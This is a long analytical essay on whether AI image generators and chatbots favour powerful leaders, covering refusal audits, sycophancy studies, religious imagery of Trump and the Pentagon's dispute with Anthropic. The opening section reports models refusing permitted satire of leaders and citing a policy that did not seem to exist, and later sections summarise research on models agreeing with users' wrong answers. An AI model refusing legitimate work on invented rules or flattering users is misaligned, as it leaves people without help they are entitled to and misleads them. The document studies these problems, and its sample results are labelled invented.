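| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some refusals cited a general policy that did not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to criticise bin Salman "or any other specific political leader", yet it made all five flyers about Trump. The pattern appeared in both Chinese and American models, though not in all the American ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused both kinds at almost the same rate.

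These refusals look more like caution than admiration. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. When they advised against protesting in a restrictive country, they often cited the danger to the user. The refusals about Lai suggest that power isn't the whole explanation, because Taiwan doesn't punish people for mocking its president. Some models may have become wary of any dispute that involves China.

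The board did not ask for praise, so its results don't show whether a model that refused to mock Xi would have flattered him. Companies have also released newer models since March. But if a chatbot screens requests for an image generator, the chatbot's caution about rulers could easily affect the pictures too.

### Whether the user's own rank matters

A chatbot can read a user's claim to work for a president, and may remember it from an earlier conversation. Studies of language models give little reason to think that the claim would get the user a better portrait.

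*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. Different claims about the user's expertise or authority over the model changed accuracy by at most two points, but wording a wrong opinion as one that the user and the model shared ("we think") reduced it by 29 points.

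Models defer to authorities other than the user. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that 11 models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when the person endorsing it was said to have more expertise. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026), attributing wrong answers to a "verified source" overturned between 45% and 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. In most of them, this had more effect than a user's claim to be an expert. An aide who wants a picture of the invented flood rescue might therefore do better to cite an official report of the rescue than to mention his job.

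Rank had a small effect in role-play. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. The models complied with harmful requests two to four percentage points more often when the requesting character had the higher rank; GPT-5's rate rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), equally capable models deferred more to a partner labelled as senior, although real differences in ability had a larger effect than labels. Researchers in both studies told the models what rank they held, so the models may partly have been playing the role they were given.

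A user's name can reveal their social status even if they don't mention it. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests for advice under Chilean names associated with high or low status. In job advice, GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with the high-status names, while Qwen-2.5 used a more positive tone with the low-status names. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. Any favouritism in image generators might vary as much between models.

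### Audits of pictures

No published audit appears to have compared heroic and mocking pictures of the same leader to see whether an image generator protects that leader from ridicule. According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, automated audits of image generators mostly examine gender, race and occupation. For example, an audit might check whether a generator draws most doctors as men.

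In the largest audit of named politicians, in 2024, AlgorithmWatch made 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E. The generators usually drew female politicians as young, white and thin, and often gave the men large chins and beards. This is a kind of unrequested flattery, but it depended on the politicians' gender rather than their rank. The pictures rarely resembled the real candidates, and some prompts naming the candidate Alexandra Geese produced pictures of geese. AlgorithmWatch judged the stereotypes by eye because it did not trust automated tools to assess people's age or race.

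Two smaller tests contain hints of selective protection. AFP reported that in NewsGuard's February 2026 test, Google's Gemini refused to show Trump with Jeffrey Epstein but made realistic pictures of Epstein with Benjamin Netanyahu, Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Keir Starmer. Google might have been protecting the president with the most power over it. It might also have been cautious because Trump knew Epstein, which would make a fake picture of them together more believable.

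Columbia Journalism Review reported in October 2025 that Gemini allowed realistic pictures of Trump, so it had no general ban on him. In the same tests, Meta's generator refused to depict only one of fifteen public figures, the singer Taylor Swift. People had widely shared sexual deepfakes of her the year before, so Meta may have been responding to abuse rather than political power.

### Opt-out lists and satire

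OpenAI's opt-out list gives singers and actors a reasonable defence against unwanted pictures, but a head of state could use it to block satire.

If a president joins OpenAI's opt-out list and the block works, nobody can use the company's generator to draw him in a cape or a clown costume. That includes his press office, but it can use another company's generator, run an open-weight model or hire an illustrator, and then publish the pictures to millions of followers. A student who wants to make a joke about him has fewer alternatives. If he joined every company's list, she might have to give up, while he would lose little.

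No serving head of state is publicly known to have joined OpenAI's opt-out list. OpenAI doesn't publish the names, so a leader could have joined quietly. In December 2026, fake pictures of Trump kissing a woman carried OpenAI's watermark, which suggests either that he had not opted out or that the block failed.

Carola Rackete, then a leading German candidate for the European Parliament, wanted to go further than an opt-out list. She told AlgorithmWatch that generators should never depict a person without consent. This rule would protect ordinary people well, but rulers are unlikely to consent to caricatures of themselves. A company could solve most of the problem by letting serving leaders opt out of realistic pictures but not obvious cartoons. It could also publish the names of leaders who opt out, so that voters know.

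### A test anyone could run

A newspaper or a student could test whether a generator protects a leader. They would write 200 heroic requests and 200 mocking ones, each with a blank for the name. A heroic request might ask for the person as a knight on a rearing horse, and a mocking one might ask for the same knight sitting in a puddle while the horse runs away. Filling in each blank first with the leader's name and then with a well-known rival's gives 800 requests.

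User complaints can suggest tests. In *Critical Usability Failure*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says Gemini refused to draw the shadow of a king having his crown knocked off and cited its rules on public figures, although the request named nobody. One unconfirmed refusal proves nothing, but the tester could make the same request about a named leader, then ask for a picture of that leader being crowned and compare the results.

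Several precautions would make the results more reliable:

- Apart from the name, the wording for the leader and the rival should be identical.
- Each request should start a new conversation with the memory feature turned off, so that earlier requests don't affect later ones.
- The tester should make every request in the same way, either through the app or through the developer interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the method of access can change how a language model behaves.
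- A picture of the wrong person should count as a refusal, and so should a mocking request that produces a dignified portrait. The Oversight Board similarly counted a satirical poem without any criticism as a refusal.
- The tester should write down these rules before seeing any results.

The results below are invented.

| Person | Heroic requests refused | Mocking requests refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
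| Leader | 4 of 200 (2%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 28 points |
| Rival | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 5 points |

The generator refuses requests to mock either politician more often than requests to praise him, but the gap is much larger for the leader (28 percentage points) than for his rival (5 points). Subtracting the rival's gap from the leader's gives a tilt of 23 points in the leader's favour. If the generator were equally restrictive about mocking all politicians, the tilt would be close to zero.

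The tester also needs to know how much of the tilt could be due to chance. If a generator refuses a share *p* of 200 requests, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/200. The variances of the four refusal rates add up to about 0.0016, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, or four percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about 15 to 31 points. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the tilt.

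This calculation treats the 800 requests as independent. If the tester wrote only ten jokes and reworded each one twenty times, the true uncertainty could be much larger.

The tilt would also miss a complete ban. If a generator refused every picture of the leader, as Midjourney did with Xi, it would refuse heroic and mocking requests equally. The leader's gap would be zero and the tilt slightly negative, even though he was completely protected from satire. The tester should therefore publish all four refusal rates as well as the tilt.

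### What else could explain a tilt

A tilt of 23 points would show that the generator protected the leader from mockery more than it protected his rival, but not that the company wanted to please him.

The same joke can mean different things about different people. A picture of a politician behind bars is a harmless exaggeration if he has never faced charges, but it could pass for news if he is on trial. A generator might refuse to depict the politician on trial this way because of its rules on deception. The tester could check this by leaving out jokes that resemble real events in either person's life.

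Fame could also matter, because a safety filter may recognise a president's face but not the opposition leader's. In the Tow Center's tests, for example, Grok and Meta's generator both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but couldn't produce an accurate likeness. Comparing heroic and mocking requests partly solves this problem, because a filter that blocked every famous face would block both kinds. The problem remains if the filter checks for insults only after it recognises someone.

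A company might also have tightened its filter after users made violent or sexual pictures of the leader. Or it might fear a law against insulting him, which is closer to deference because the company's fear comes from the leader's power.

Political bias could also make image generators appear to favour the powerful. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that chatbots tended to write more positively about left-of-centre public figures than about right-of-centre ones. If image generators had the same bias, they would flatter a left-wing president more than a right-wing rival because of his politics rather than his office.

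Repeating the test after a change of government would help to separate these explanations. If the protection moved to the new president, the office would probably be the reason for it. If it stayed with the old one, his fame, his party or past abuse would be a better explanation. Testing leaders from different parties in several countries would also help.

### Equal treatment for praise and mockery

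A company could adopt a rule that if its generator lets people praise a leader, it must also let them mock the same leader. Under this rule, a generator that draws the president as a superhero should also draw him tangled in his cape if someone asks.

This rule doesn't require the company to decide whether a government is legitimate, and outsiders can test whether the company follows it. It also fits international human rights standards, which strongly protect political criticism. The Oversight Board argues that AI companies, like other businesses, have a responsibility to respect those standards even where national law conflicts with them.

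A company that lets users mock a junta leader shouldn't have to make heroic posters of him for schools when he asks, because he has soldiers and state television and his critics don't.

A company could technically comply with the rule by banning all pictures of a ruler, which would bring back the Xi ban. It should therefore not single out particular leaders for such a ban. A ban on pictures of all serving politicians would also restrict satirists, but at least it wouldn't give special protection to the ruler the company fears most.

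Some mockery should remain off limits:

- **Sexual images.** A generator should refuse to make sexual pictures of a leader without consent, as it should for anyone else. Satirists have plenty of other ways to ridicule him.
- **Threats.** A picture that encourages someone to attack the leader is dangerous whatever the joke. The Oversight Board's test suggests that companies can apply this limit evenly. The models refused 94% of requests for violent material about permissive countries' authorities and 92% of those about restrictive ones.
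- **False records.** If the company refuses to make a realistic photograph of the leader rescuing a child from a flood, it should also refuse to make one of him running away and leaving the child behind. It could still draw both scenes as cartoons.

A company that wanted to protect a leader could stretch these limits, for instance by treating a cartoon of him slipping on a banana skin as a threat of violence. The tester could catch this by including jokes like this in the matched requests and checking whether the rival gets the same protection.

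The hardest objection is Holz's concern for users who live under the ruler they want to mock. A company can warn them of the risk, or block the pictures only in the country where making them could lead to prison. Social media companies already use country-by-country blocks to comply with restrictive laws. A block would still deprive people in that country of satire, but an exile in Toronto could make her picture.

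## Whether religious portrayals need a rule of their own

An admirer who wants a picture of a president as the saviour and a satirist who wants one of him as a false messiah may type almost the same request. Neither picture would fool anyone, but believers could object to both. Companies that run image generators have to decide whether that objection is a reason to refuse. The best-documented case is Donald Trump's picture of April 2026.

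### The picture of April 2026

On the evening of Sunday 12 April, which was Orthodox Easter, Trump attacked Pope Leo XIV, a critic of the war in Iran, as "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy". Less than an hour later he posted a picture, in the style of a painting, of himself in a white robe and a red cloak. In it he holds a glowing orb in one hand and rests the other on the forehead of a man in a hospital bed, with eagles, fireworks and the Statue of Liberty around them.

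Some of the angriest critics were Trump's allies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump post appearing to depict him as Jesus removed amid backlash* quotes Megan Basham, a conservative Protestant commentator, who called the picture "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy" and said he should ask forgiveness from the American people and then from God. The Catholic podcaster Michael Knowles thought Trump meant it as a sort of trolling but still called it sacrilegious, according to Christian Today's *Christian reactions to Trump's AI 'Jesus' image*. But Axios' *Christians condemn Trump post depicting him as Jesus-like figure* (2026) reported that Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump ally, said people upset about a meme needed to "chill out".

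The picture disappeared from Trump's account on Monday, after more than 12 hours. He told reporters that he had posted it himself, thinking it showed him as a doctor and had to do with the Red Cross, although nothing in it referred to the Red Cross. He said he took it down because he didn't want anybody to be confused, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Bizarre Explanation for AI 'Jesus' Meme Backfires* (2026).

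The original picture came from outside Trump's office. Lead Stories' *President Trump DID Share A Depiction Of Himself As A Christ-Like Healer* (2026) found a nearly identical version that Nick Adams, a pro-Trump influencer, had posted on X on 4 February. Somebody later replaced a soldier in the sky with a winged figure that some viewers took for a horned demon. According to Axios' *Trump discussed "Jesus" meme with Bill Pulte before posting it, sources say* (2026), two advisers said Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had brought the picture to Trump's attention, but a third said Pulte did not provide it.

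### What the polls show

Between 24 and 28 April, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled about 1,270 American adults on their reaction to the post. Of these, 87% reacted negatively, including 69% who felt strongly, and 9% reacted positively. The negative share was 80% among people who voted for Trump in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poll finds broad rejection of religion-related messages from Trump, Hegseth* (2026), and 73% among Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026).

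A differently worded question produced a milder result. Angus Reid Institute's *Roiling the religious right* (2026) asked 1,490 Americans whether the post was just a joke or went too far, and 68% said it went too far. Half of MAGA supporters called it a joke. People can dislike a picture they consider a joke, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Only 12% of Americans accepted that the picture was meant to show a doctor.

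These answers don't show that Trump lost support because of the picture. *Americans have favorable view of Pope Leo* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reported that 87% of white evangelical Christians reacted negatively to it, yet about seven in ten still approved of his performance as president. His overall approval in the same series of polls was 37%, down from 39% in February, a change within the margin of error.

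Other pollsters found small declines. The research institute PRRI found that 36% of Americans viewed Trump favourably in February (PRRI's *New Poll* (2026)) and 34% in May (PRRI's *Amid Ongoing War in Iran, Trump Support Drops Among Independents* (2026)). Pew Research Center (2026) found that approval among his 2024 voters had fallen from 83% in January to 78% by late April. But Americans were also unhappy about the war and the cost of living, so the picture could have reduced his support slightly or not at all. Measuring its effect would have required an experiment that showed it to only some voters, chosen at random.

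The polls do show that a flattering picture can repel many of the leader's own supporters.

### The picture of Trump as pope

Catholics objected to the May 2025 picture of Trump as pope partly because of its timing. Pope Francis had died on 21 April, and the cardinals were about to choose his successor. The New York State Catholic Conference wrote, "Do not mock us," according to TheWrap's *Trump Condemned by New York Catholic Leaders Over Image of Himself*.

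The bishops who spoke out disagreed about how serious the picture was. Thomas Paprocki of Springfield, Illinois, called it deeply offensive to Catholics in mourning and said Trump should apologise. Robert Barron of Winona-Rochester, Minnesota, called it a bad joke but saw no disdain for the Church in it. Scanlon (2025) reports both remarks in *Trump dismisses criticism of AI image showing him as pope* and notes that some Catholics, including Vice President JD Vance, defended the picture. Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York said it "wasn't good" and used an Italian phrase for making a bad impression (USCCB's *AI image of Trump as pope was 'not good'* (2025)). National Catholic Reporter (2025) found that only a few bishops had addressed the picture directly by the morning of 4 May.

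A president who dresses as a pope takes on the dignity of an office held by a man, whereas one who poses as Christ puts himself in the place of someone Christians worship. The Catholic author Matt Fradd made a similar distinction in April 2026. According to Christian Today, he considered Trump's criticism of Pope Leo ordinary political debate but thought it was blasphemy for Trump to depict himself as Jesus.

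### What different traditions object to

A company could refuse a religious portrayal of a leader for four reasons: it offends believers, it misuses a sacred figure, it presents the leader's rule as approved by God, or it incites violence or hatred. How far each reason applies depends on the tradition and on what the picture shows.

In April, Knowles objected to a man putting himself "in the position of Christ", not to pictures of Christ, which Christians have painted for most of their history. In Acts 12, an angel strikes down King Herod for something similar. Herod gives a speech in his royal robes, the crowd shouts that his is the voice of a god, and he does not give the glory to God. But Christian artists have not always avoided resembling Christ. In 1500, Albrecht Dürer painted himself in a pose that closely resembles traditional images of him.

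Many Muslims object to any pictures of the Prophet Muhammad, however respectful. The Quran does not explicitly ban them, but some hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) warn that God will punish people who make images. Muslims have not always agreed, and some Persian and Ottoman manuscripts show him. Giving Muhammad a president's face would cause a further problem, because the Quran calls him the seal of the prophets, which most Muslims take to mean that no prophet can follow him.

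Muslims also honour Jesus as a prophet. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, condemned the "desecration of Jesus" the day after Trump's post, according to the National Catholic Register's *President Trump’s Criticism of Pope Leo XIV Sparks Global Reaction*.

Hindus commonly worship before images of gods, and many believe that a god can descend to earth in human form. This leaves more room for comparing a person to a god, but a ruler can still go too far. The Bhagavata Purana, a Hindu scripture, tells of a king named Paundraka who claims Krishna's divine title and wears copies of Krishna's emblems, until Krishna kills him. When admirers of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, built a temple to him in Gujarat in 2015, Modi said he was appalled and that the temple went against India's traditions.

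A picture of a leader at prayer does not put him in a sacred figure's place. Believers might still accuse him of hypocrisy, since Jesus criticises people who pray to be seen (Matthew 6) and the Quran condemns those who make a show of prayer.

| Reason to refuse | Leader as Christ | Leader as Muhammad | Leader as a Hindu deity | Leader at prayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence to believers | Widespread | Probably severe, however respectful the picture | Depends on the deity and the treatment | Slight |
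| Misuse of a sacred figure | Yes, for many Christians | Yes, for most Muslims | Yes, for some Hindus | No |
| Claim of divine sanction | Implied | Implied | Implied | Only if the scene or caption suggests that God chose him |
| Incitement | Only if the picture also targets people | Only if the picture also targets people | Only if the picture also targets people | Only if the picture also targets people |

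### Offence and sacrilege

Offence is real, but it is a poor basis for a rule. A company would have to decide how many offended people were enough, which would favour large religions over small ones. Negative reactions also don't measure religious hurt well. In Guskin and Schreier's figures, 75% of Americans with no religion reacted strongly against the April picture, compared with 61% of white evangelicals. Many of the non-religious were probably reacting to Trump or to his vanity.

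The charge of misusing a sacred figure does not depend on how many people complain. Brilyn Hollyhand, a young Republican commentator, put it well when he wrote that "faith is not a prop" (quoted in The Financial Express, *Trump posts AI image of himself as Jesus-like figure, drawing outrage*, 2026). This is a good reason for a believer to condemn the picture. But a company that refused to make such pictures for this reason would need to decide which figures are sacred and what counts as misuse, and believers disagree about both. It would also have to explain why an actor could appear as Christ on a poster for a passion play.

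### Divine sanction

A claim of divine sanction should also worry nonreligious people. If God chose the president, his opponents are resisting God as well as a politician, and a court that rules against him looks impious. Paul Erickson, a Lutheran bishop in Milwaukee, told Axios that the April picture was an attempt to ally political leadership with "divine providence".

A picture can convey the claim without showing the leader as a god. On 15 April, two days after deleting the first picture, Trump reposted one in which Jesus embraces him in front of an American flag. The original caption suggested that God might be "playing his Trump card", according to Cyprus Mail (2026). In SBS News' *From Jesus imagery to a 'holy war'*, David Smith, who studies American politics at the University of Sydney, distinguished between saying that Jesus looks after Trump and likening Trump to Jesus, and thought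 Trump did not understand the difference. The distinction matters a great deal to Christians, but the embrace arguably makes the stronger political claim, because its caption presents him as God's chosen instrument. Adams had captioned the healing picture with a remark that Trump was healing a sick nation, which may have been only a metaphor.

A rule against sacrilege would therefore stop the healing picture and might allow the embrace. Under the criteria for people who hold power, an elected president could have either picture, while a junta that wanted them for schools could have neither. Those criteria already cover claims about a leader's right to rule, so claims of divine sanction don't need a separate rule.

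### Incitement

A picture of a leader healing the sick doesn't encourage violence, but one of him as an avenging god trampling worshippers of another faith might. A company should refuse the second picture for the same reason it would refuse a secular picture of soldiers trampling those worshippers.

Context can make a religious picture more dangerous. SBS News reported that American soldiers made more than 100 complaints about commanders' extremist language during the Iran war. According to one complaint, superiors said that Jesus had anointed Trump to bring about Armageddon. In those circumstances, a picture of Trump as Christ blessing bombers would be more worrying than the hospital scene. However, there is no evidence that either picture he posted led to violence.

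Inciting violence is different from provoking people who then choose it. After the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten published cartoons of Muhammad in 2005, scores of people died in protests and riots in several countries. A company may reasonably worry about its staff and users, but if it refuses every picture that could provoke violence, people who make threats will decide what everyone else can draw.

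### OpenAI's mixed category and other companies' rules

The Images 2.5 system card shows that OpenAI tests for problems with religious pictures, but not how it would handle a leader who asked to appear as Christ. OpenAI reports the results under "Other (e.g., religious figures)", which also includes religious satire, fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and requests based on uploaded pictures. With the Sunburst model, 74.5% of prompts in this category led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 23.9%, and 1.64% produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user.

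The overall rate of 1.64% is weak evidence about religious pictures. Suppose the category contained 1,000 prompts, 50 of them about religious figures, and 16 of the 1,000 produced an unsafe picture. The failure rate for the religious prompts would be 32% if they accounted for all 16 failures and zero if they accounted for none, but the overall rate would be the same either way.

Even a separate figure for religious pictures would not settle the matter, because OpenAI hasn't said whether a reverent picture of a president as Christ would break its rules. To make the results useful, the company would also need to publish the rule and some sample prompts.

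Other companies' rules are not much clearer. Microsoft has prohibited users of its Image Creator from attacking or degrading people because of their religious affiliation, which protects believers but not necessarily the figures they revere. Midjourney bans derogatory content, but it is just as unclear whether the ban covers those figures. Google and xAI have no published rule specifically about depicting a leader as a sacred figure.

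### The danger of religious censorship

The main objection to a rule against sacrilege is that it would turn an image company into a religious censor. Its staff would have to settle questions on which even two Catholic bishops disagreed in 2025. The rule could also give rulers an easy defence against ridicule. If a leader says that God chose him, the obvious joke is to draw him with a halo that has slipped over his eyes, or as a messiah who can't walk on water. A generator that refused all such pictures would protect him from satire on the subject of his most extravagant claim. This is a practical concern because OpenAI has listed religious satire among the things its safeguards should protect against.

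Governments have used similar rules against their citizens. Iran, whose president condemned the desecration of Jesus, executed two men for blasphemy in 2023. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded in 2011 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the main treaty on civil and political rights, except in narrow cases involving incitement. Private companies are not parties to that treaty, but its distinction between insulting a religion and inciting hatred of its followers would work well for them too.

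A company could refuse sacrilegious pictures only when a leader's office asks for them. That rule would protect satirists, but the company would still have to define sacrilege, and the rule would not have stopped the supporter who made the April picture. Christians got that picture removed within a day by criticising it. Citizens of a dictatorship might not be able to do the same, but the dictator's unchecked power is a better reason to refuse him than sacrilege is.

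Companies therefore don't need a separate rule for religious portrayals. They should allow obviously fictional ones on the same terms as crowns and capes, and let critics use the same sacred imagery to mock the leader. They should be more careful with a realistic picture of a leader at prayer, even though it is the least offensive of the four cases. If he never went to the church in the picture, it shows an act of devotion that didn't happen and that religious voters might reward, so it needs a visible label, just as the invented flood rescue does.

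## Whether a company can refuse a government

Before a company can refuse to make school posters of a junta leader, it has to know that the order comes from the junta. It should also expect the junta to look for another supplier, and perhaps to look for a way to punish the company for refusing.

### Who is asking

An aide who signs up for a consumer app gives the company an email address and perhaps a card number. The company can usually see the aide's requests, and an office that makes portraits every day will leave a pattern. But the aide needn't mention the president on the account, and a devoted supporter might leave the same pattern.

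An app that guessed which users work for the president could be wrong about almost everyone it flagged. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people ask the app for pictures of the president in one month, and 50 of them work for him. A detector that recognised 90% of his staff and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 45 aides and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one in 200 of the flagged accounts would belong to an aide.

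A developer interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, makes the user even harder to identify. If a consultant builds a portrait app for a ministry, the model maker sees the consultant's account and the number of pictures, but may never learn that the ministry is involved.

A company that contracts with a government knows who its customer is but may not be able to see how its model is used. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests to its language model, Claude, or directly see how staff used it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic could forbid a use in the contract but had no technical means of preventing it.

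| Route | What the company knows about the customer | What it sees of the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | An email address and perhaps payment details | Usually all of them |
| Developer interface | The developer's account and how much it uses | Usually the requests, but not who typed them |
| Government contract | The agency's name | Whatever the contract allows, which may be nothing |

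A press office might accept closer supervision than an army would, though any government has good reasons to keep its drafts private.

Government bodies also use ordinary commercial products. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. When Anthropic found out, it worked with the government and its own partners to fix the problem. A press office with an ordinary account could go unnoticed for much longer, because it would have no reason to complain if the generator made the pictures it wanted.

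A company could ask government offices to identify themselves. But if verified accounts face stricter rules, aides have a reason to use personal ones. The company would have to offer something in return, such as better security, and the offices that most needed watching would probably still not identify themselves. Verification also wouldn't cover pictures that a leader copies from supporters.

Rules about the picture avoid most of this trouble. A fake news photograph of a flood rescue misleads people no matter who ordered it, so the company doesn't need to know whether the user works for the president.

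### What another generator could do

Open-weight models were already good enough for most flattering pictures by the end of 2025, and anyone who downloaded one then can still use it. A version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image released in September 2025 could combine up to three pictures, so an aide could use it to combine a portrait of the president with a photograph of a flood. In October 2025, HunyuanImage 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked first, ahead of Google's generator, on LMArena, a site where people vote between pictures from unnamed models.

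HunyuanImage 3.0 needs several expensive data-centre processors, but Alibaba's much smaller Z-Image-Turbo, released in November 2025, runs on a single gaming graphics card. If a model draws the president's face badly, a technician can train a small add-on with a few dozen photographs of him, which his office already has.

One company's refusal would therefore be a small obstacle for a head of state. Renting a suitable processor costs a few dollars an hour, and the main expense is someone who knows how to use it. The White House could probably find such a person, since it recently produced a series of old-fashioned video games, including a copy of Tetris called "Build the Wall" (Boak, 2026, *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself*).

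The loss of quality would also be small for a picture of a president in a cape. It might matter more for a convincing photograph of a crowded rescue, because the best commercial generators probably still follow complicated instructions more reliably.

Refusal could cause some delay, because setting up a model might take days the first time. That is too slow for a quick joke like the White House's picture of Trump in a crown, but the delay would disappear once the model was running.

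Refusing also lets the company avoid endorsing the picture, or at least helping to make it. But most viewers don't know which generator made a picture, so they wouldn't notice that a respected company had declined. If the office switched to an open-weight model after a refusal, the picture would usually lack a provenance mark, which might make a realistic fake harder for journalists to expose.

The office might not need to run its own model, since other companies would want its business. At a meeting in February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

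### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

That meeting was part of the best-documented case of a government punishing an AI company for limiting how the government could use its AI. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but it shows what a company might risk by refusing a president.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth gave the company three days to comply and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

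Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation came in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, described it as the first applied to an American company.

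The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no good evidence that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

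On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two judges decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

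Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

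Neither case concerned pictures. The appeals court was considering a product that the Pentagon and its contractors had built into their systems. A consumer app that refuses to draw the president as a king doesn't threaten any such system, so the 2018 law would be a poor fit.

But a president can hurt a company without winning in court. Judge Lin first suspended the measures on 26 March, a month after Trump's order. By then many contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. One of Anthropic's partners replaced it with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force.

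Anthropic accepted that risk over weapons and surveillance, but a company would be less likely to accept it over a portrait, particularly if it also sold the government other software. An image company would also have less bargaining power. Officials kept talking to Anthropic partly because they wanted its Mythos model for cybersecurity, but no government depends on one particular image generator for flattering portraits.

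### Governments that punish mockery

No government is known to have punished an image company for refusing to flatter its leader. The cases closest to the subject concern insults.

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) puts the number at about 50. That September a court ordered Grok's whole X account blocked, but people in Türkiye could still open it when Nazli reported the order in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* (2025). Since February 2025 Turkish courts have also blocked at least 12 Grok posts on grounds of national security and public order, including allegations of favouritism by officials, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks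 at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026).

Governments can prosecute users as well as block their posts. Insulting the Turkish president carries a prison sentence of up to four years. In 2016 a court gave Rifat Çetin a suspended sentence for sharing pictures that compared Erdoğan to Gollum, the shrivelled creature from *The Lord of the Rings*.

Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, and in 2023 a court there jailed a man for selling calendars with cartoons of yellow ducks that it decided mocked the king. A filter that only detected the king's face would not have flagged the cartoons.

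In China, the police can detain people who mock Xi Jinping under a vague offence called "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The country's advertising law also bans the use of officials' names or images in advertisements, even when the portrayal is flattering.

None of these laws requires a company to make a heroic portrait on request, so refusing one would not normally break them. But they make mockery riskier than praise, so a company that only wanted to stay out of trouble in Türkiye or Thailand would draw the leader as a hero and refuse to draw him as a clown. Someone testing its generator would then find that it favoured the leader, even if nobody at the company admired him.

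A state can also block a whole service. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, because people were using it to make sexual images without consent, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka uygulamaları birçok ülkede cinsel içerik ve istismar nedeniyle soruşturuluyor* (2026). Those governments had a serious reason, but a ruler who was merely offended could use the same power, though it would not remove models that people had already downloaded.

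### Responses short of refusal

When an aide asks for a picture of the invented flood rescue, the generator could offer an obvious illustration or a photorealistic image with a visible label. The company doesn't have to guess who the aide is, because everyone gets the same offer. The aide still gets a usable picture, so the office has less reason to complain or switch to another generator.

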